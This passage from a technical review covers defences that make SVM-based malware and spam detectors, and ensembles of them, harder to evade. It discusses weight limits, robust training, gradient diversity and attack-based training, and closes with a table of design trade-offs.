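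A single RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, but this result is less certain. The integer program does not cover curved boundaries, so the attacks on the SVM used gradient descent and similar searches, which may have missed smaller changes. Integer programming also assumes full knowledge of the target, so it gives the worst case, and the tests with surrogates are still necessary.

### Limiting the weights of a single SVM

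A designer who wants a linear detector can make it harder to evade without any ensemble. Changing k binary features lowers a linear score by at most k times the largest absolute weight. An attacker therefore needs more than

g(x) / max|wⱼ|

changes, or at least that many if the score may end exactly on the threshold. Limiting the largest weight raises this minimum, provided that the scores of malicious inputs do not shrink in proportion.

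Robust optimization leads to the same remedy. To train an SVM that withstands the worst change of total size r to each training example, one can replace the usual margin condition with

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + r·max|wⱼ|.

Kurtz derives this condition for general measures of distance. The condition uses the largest weight when distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, and the length of w when distance is Euclidean. Ordinary SVM training penalizes the length of w, so it does not give the best protection against an attacker who changes a few features completely.

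Demontis and colleagues kept the ordinary training objective but required every weight to lie between a lower and an upper limit. They compared the resulting detector with a single unrestricted SVM and an average of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the examples and 50% of the features. All the detectors drew on the same pool of 10,000 features.

Without an attack, the ensemble did best, catching more than 96% of the malware. The unrestricted SVM came next, followed closely by the SVM with limited weights. When an attacker with full knowledge changed two features, the unrestricted SVM's detection rate fell to 60%. The attacker had to change fifteen features to reduce the detection rate of the SVM with limited weights to the same level. The SVM with limited weights also held up better than the ensemble, both against this attacker and against one who used a surrogate.

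Much of the difference comes from the size of the largest weights, which averaged about 2.5 for the unrestricted SVM, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for the SVM with limited weights.

Setting separate limits for positive and negative weights also helps, because an attacker who can only add features relies on the negative ones. Demontis and colleagues' tuning procedure selected tighter limits for negative weights. With limits of −0.1 and 0.5, for example, an attacker would have to add at least five harmless features to match the effect of removing one feature with a weight of 0.5. The attacker mostly added features when facing the unrestricted SVM, but mostly had to remove them when the weights were limited. Removing features risks breaking the app.

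The method requires many features, some of them redundant, so the detector's decisions are harder to explain than those of an SVM that relies on a few. It also cannot help once the attacker has changed so many features that the malware looks like a harmless app, because no training method can separate the two classes when the features no longer distinguish them.

The method is easy to apply. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a later version that lowers any weight above the limit to the limit after each training step. The researchers checked this version with Demontis and colleagues and tried many values to find the best limit.

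This comparison covers one dataset and one ensemble design. Demontis and colleagues used C = 1 throughout, after finding that C made little difference to ordinary accuracy, so another value might have made the ensemble or the unrestricted SVM harder to evade. Even so, an SVM with limited weights is the baseline a new linear ensemble should beat.

### Training members to have different gradients

Averaging makes evasion harder when the members' gradients point in different directions. A designer can encourage this by training the members together and adding a penalty for each pair with similar gradients:

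total loss = sum of the members' losses + λ Σ cos θₘₙ,

where θₘₙ is the angle between the gradients of members m and n.

Accuracy limits how much diversity can help. Let u be the direction from the average legitimate input to the average malicious one, and suppose the cosine between u and each linear member's weight vector is at least c. If an input lies at distance 1 from every member's boundary, moving it by 1/c in the direction opposite to u evades all the members, whatever the angles between their weight vectors. With c = 0.5, diversity can at most double the change needed.

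Members with curved boundaries also have to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on how well attacks transfer between neural networks in *TRS*, and concluded that different gradients alone are not enough. A short calculation shows why. If an attacker moves an input by a distance of ε, a member's score falls by at most

ε‖∇g‖ cos θ + βε²/2,

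where θ is the angle between the change and the direction that lowers the score fastest, and β is the greatest rate at which the gradient can change.

Suppose the attacker plans the change on another member whose gradient is at a right angle to this member's. The first term is then zero. If this member's score starts at 1, the change must have a length of at least √(2/β) to evade it, which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 0.5 when β is 8. For a linear SVM, β is zero, so the change never evades it. For an RBF SVM, β is at most 2γ Σ αᵢ, so a smaller γ makes the machine smoother if the coefficients stay the same.

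Choosing γ for an RBF SVM only by how often gradient descent fails might make the SVM harder to attack by that method but no more secure. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) found on digits and spam that a less smooth kernel could make a single SVM much more robust to gradient descent. With a large γ, however, the score is almost flat far from the training examples, so gradient descent has little to follow even where a small evading change may exist. Han and Rubinstein also designed a different attack, which follows the ratio of the classes' scores.

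Defences for neural networks have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences this way. One of these defences trained the members of an ensemble to differ in how they ranked the less likely classes. But members can disagree about which wrong class is most likely and still be fooled by the same changes to an input. This training would not apply to a spam filter, which has only two classes and so only one wrong class to rank.

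Later research has been somewhat more favourable to ensembles whose members each learn from attacks. Deng and Mu (2023) proved in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* that, under certain assumptions, such an ensemble can make fewer errors than a single network on difficult inputs. They then took the attacks that were hardest for the whole ensemble and divided them among its members for training. This improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17% on small colour images. Their results concern neural networks, and nobody seems to have tested the method on SVMs.

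### Training on attacks

Kurtz's robust ensemble is the closest equivalent for SVMs. The first member is an SVM trained to withstand any change up to a chosen size. The algorithm then changes each training example, within the same limit, so that as many existing members as possible misclassify it. It trains the next member on the changed examples and repeats the process. An example that c of the existing members classify correctly gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2c), so the examples that the most members misclassify count most in training the new one.

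Kurtz compared robust ensembles of 15 members with a bagged ensemble and a single robust SVM, using breast cancer records, small images of digits and artificial data. The robust ensemble's results depended much less on the size of change chosen for training than the single robust SVM's did, though it was sometimes slightly less accurate. This helps because a designer does not know how large a change attackers will make. The datasets had at most 1,797 examples. The tests used attackers with full knowledge, so they do not show how the ensemble would perform against attackers who rely on a surrogate.

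Training on one kind of attack can make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on images in which the attack had changed up to 28 pixels. By the number of changed pixels, the retrained trees were harder to evade than any other classifier tested, but by the other three measures they were easier to evade than the original trees.

*CARE* found the same problem with security data. On network traffic, a detector trained on an equal mixture of attacks stopped about 98% of most attacks but only 5% of one kind. *CARE* then chose the mixture that maximized the number of inputs the detector stopped under every attack. Against the worst attack, the new detectors stopped between 82% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

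That result is probably too favourable, because the mixture was chosen and tested on the same kinds of attack. A supposedly stronger, adaptive attack gave the same figures as the worst individual attack in every case, so it did not make the test harder. A designer should keep at least one kind of attack out of training and use it only in the final test.

### Security ensembles in 2025 and 2026

The belief that ensembles resist attacks better than single models is still common. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) repeats it and describes a Windows malware detector that combines random forests and logistic regression using a weighted average of their probabilities. The detector is the target in a study of attacks, which is a better use of an ensemble than assuming it is secure.

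Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues came closer to a proper test of their 2026 ensemble by removing its components one at a time. The attack succeeded 32% of the time against the complete ensemble. Removing their method of choosing features raised this to 51%, while removing the random picks or the noise added to the training data made little difference. However, they did not include a single SVM trained with the same added noise for comparison.

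The method also gives many members the same features, because each member takes the top features from one of three rankings. This may be reasonable if those features really are hard to manipulate, but if an attacker finds a way to change one of them, many members will be affected at once.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained a program by trial and error to decide how to modify a malicious app and when to submit it to the detector, using only the detector's verdicts. The program succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven Android detectors, and what it learned carried over to other detectors and sets of features. Retraining detectors on its attacks also protected them more broadly than retraining on attacks from earlier methods. The result isn't specific to ensembles, but it gives testers a stronger attacker that needs neither the detector's weights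 nor a surrogate model.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that no single defence worked against both attacks that follow gradients and attacks that rewrite a program while preserving its structure. It suggests training one detector against each kind and flagging any file that either one flags, so an attacker would have to evade both. This has a clearer rationale than simply adding members, because each member has a different job. However, the researchers have not tested the proposal, and they note that it may raise more false alarms.

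Another option is to choose features that attackers cannot freely change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) does this by using examples of attacks to learn which features an attacker can control. Its experiments show a trade-off between robustness and ordinary detection. An ensemble could use such features, but the protection would come from the features, so a single SVM could have it too.

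The table lists the main choices for someone building an SVM detector.

| Design choice | Attacker it helps against | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One linear SVM with limited weights | One who changes a few features, with full knowledge or a surrogate | Slightly lower detection; needs many features |
| Averaging members with random features | One with full knowledge, if a few features dominate the single SVM | Can be easier to evade for attackers with little data |
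| Blocking on any single flag | One who can evade some members but not all | More false alarms, or more missed attacks at the same false alarm rate |
| Reviewing inputs on which members disagree | One who plans on a single-SVM surrogate | Review work; depends on each member's share of the features |
| Picking members at random | One who relies on a few queries | Lets some smaller changes through part of the time |
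| Training members to have different gradients | One whose change would otherwise fool most members | Limited by accuracy; little evidence for SVMs |
| Training on simulated attacks | One who uses similar attacks | Can increase vulnerability to other attacks |
| Features that are hard to change | Any attacker, as long as the features stay hard to change | Lower ordinary detection |
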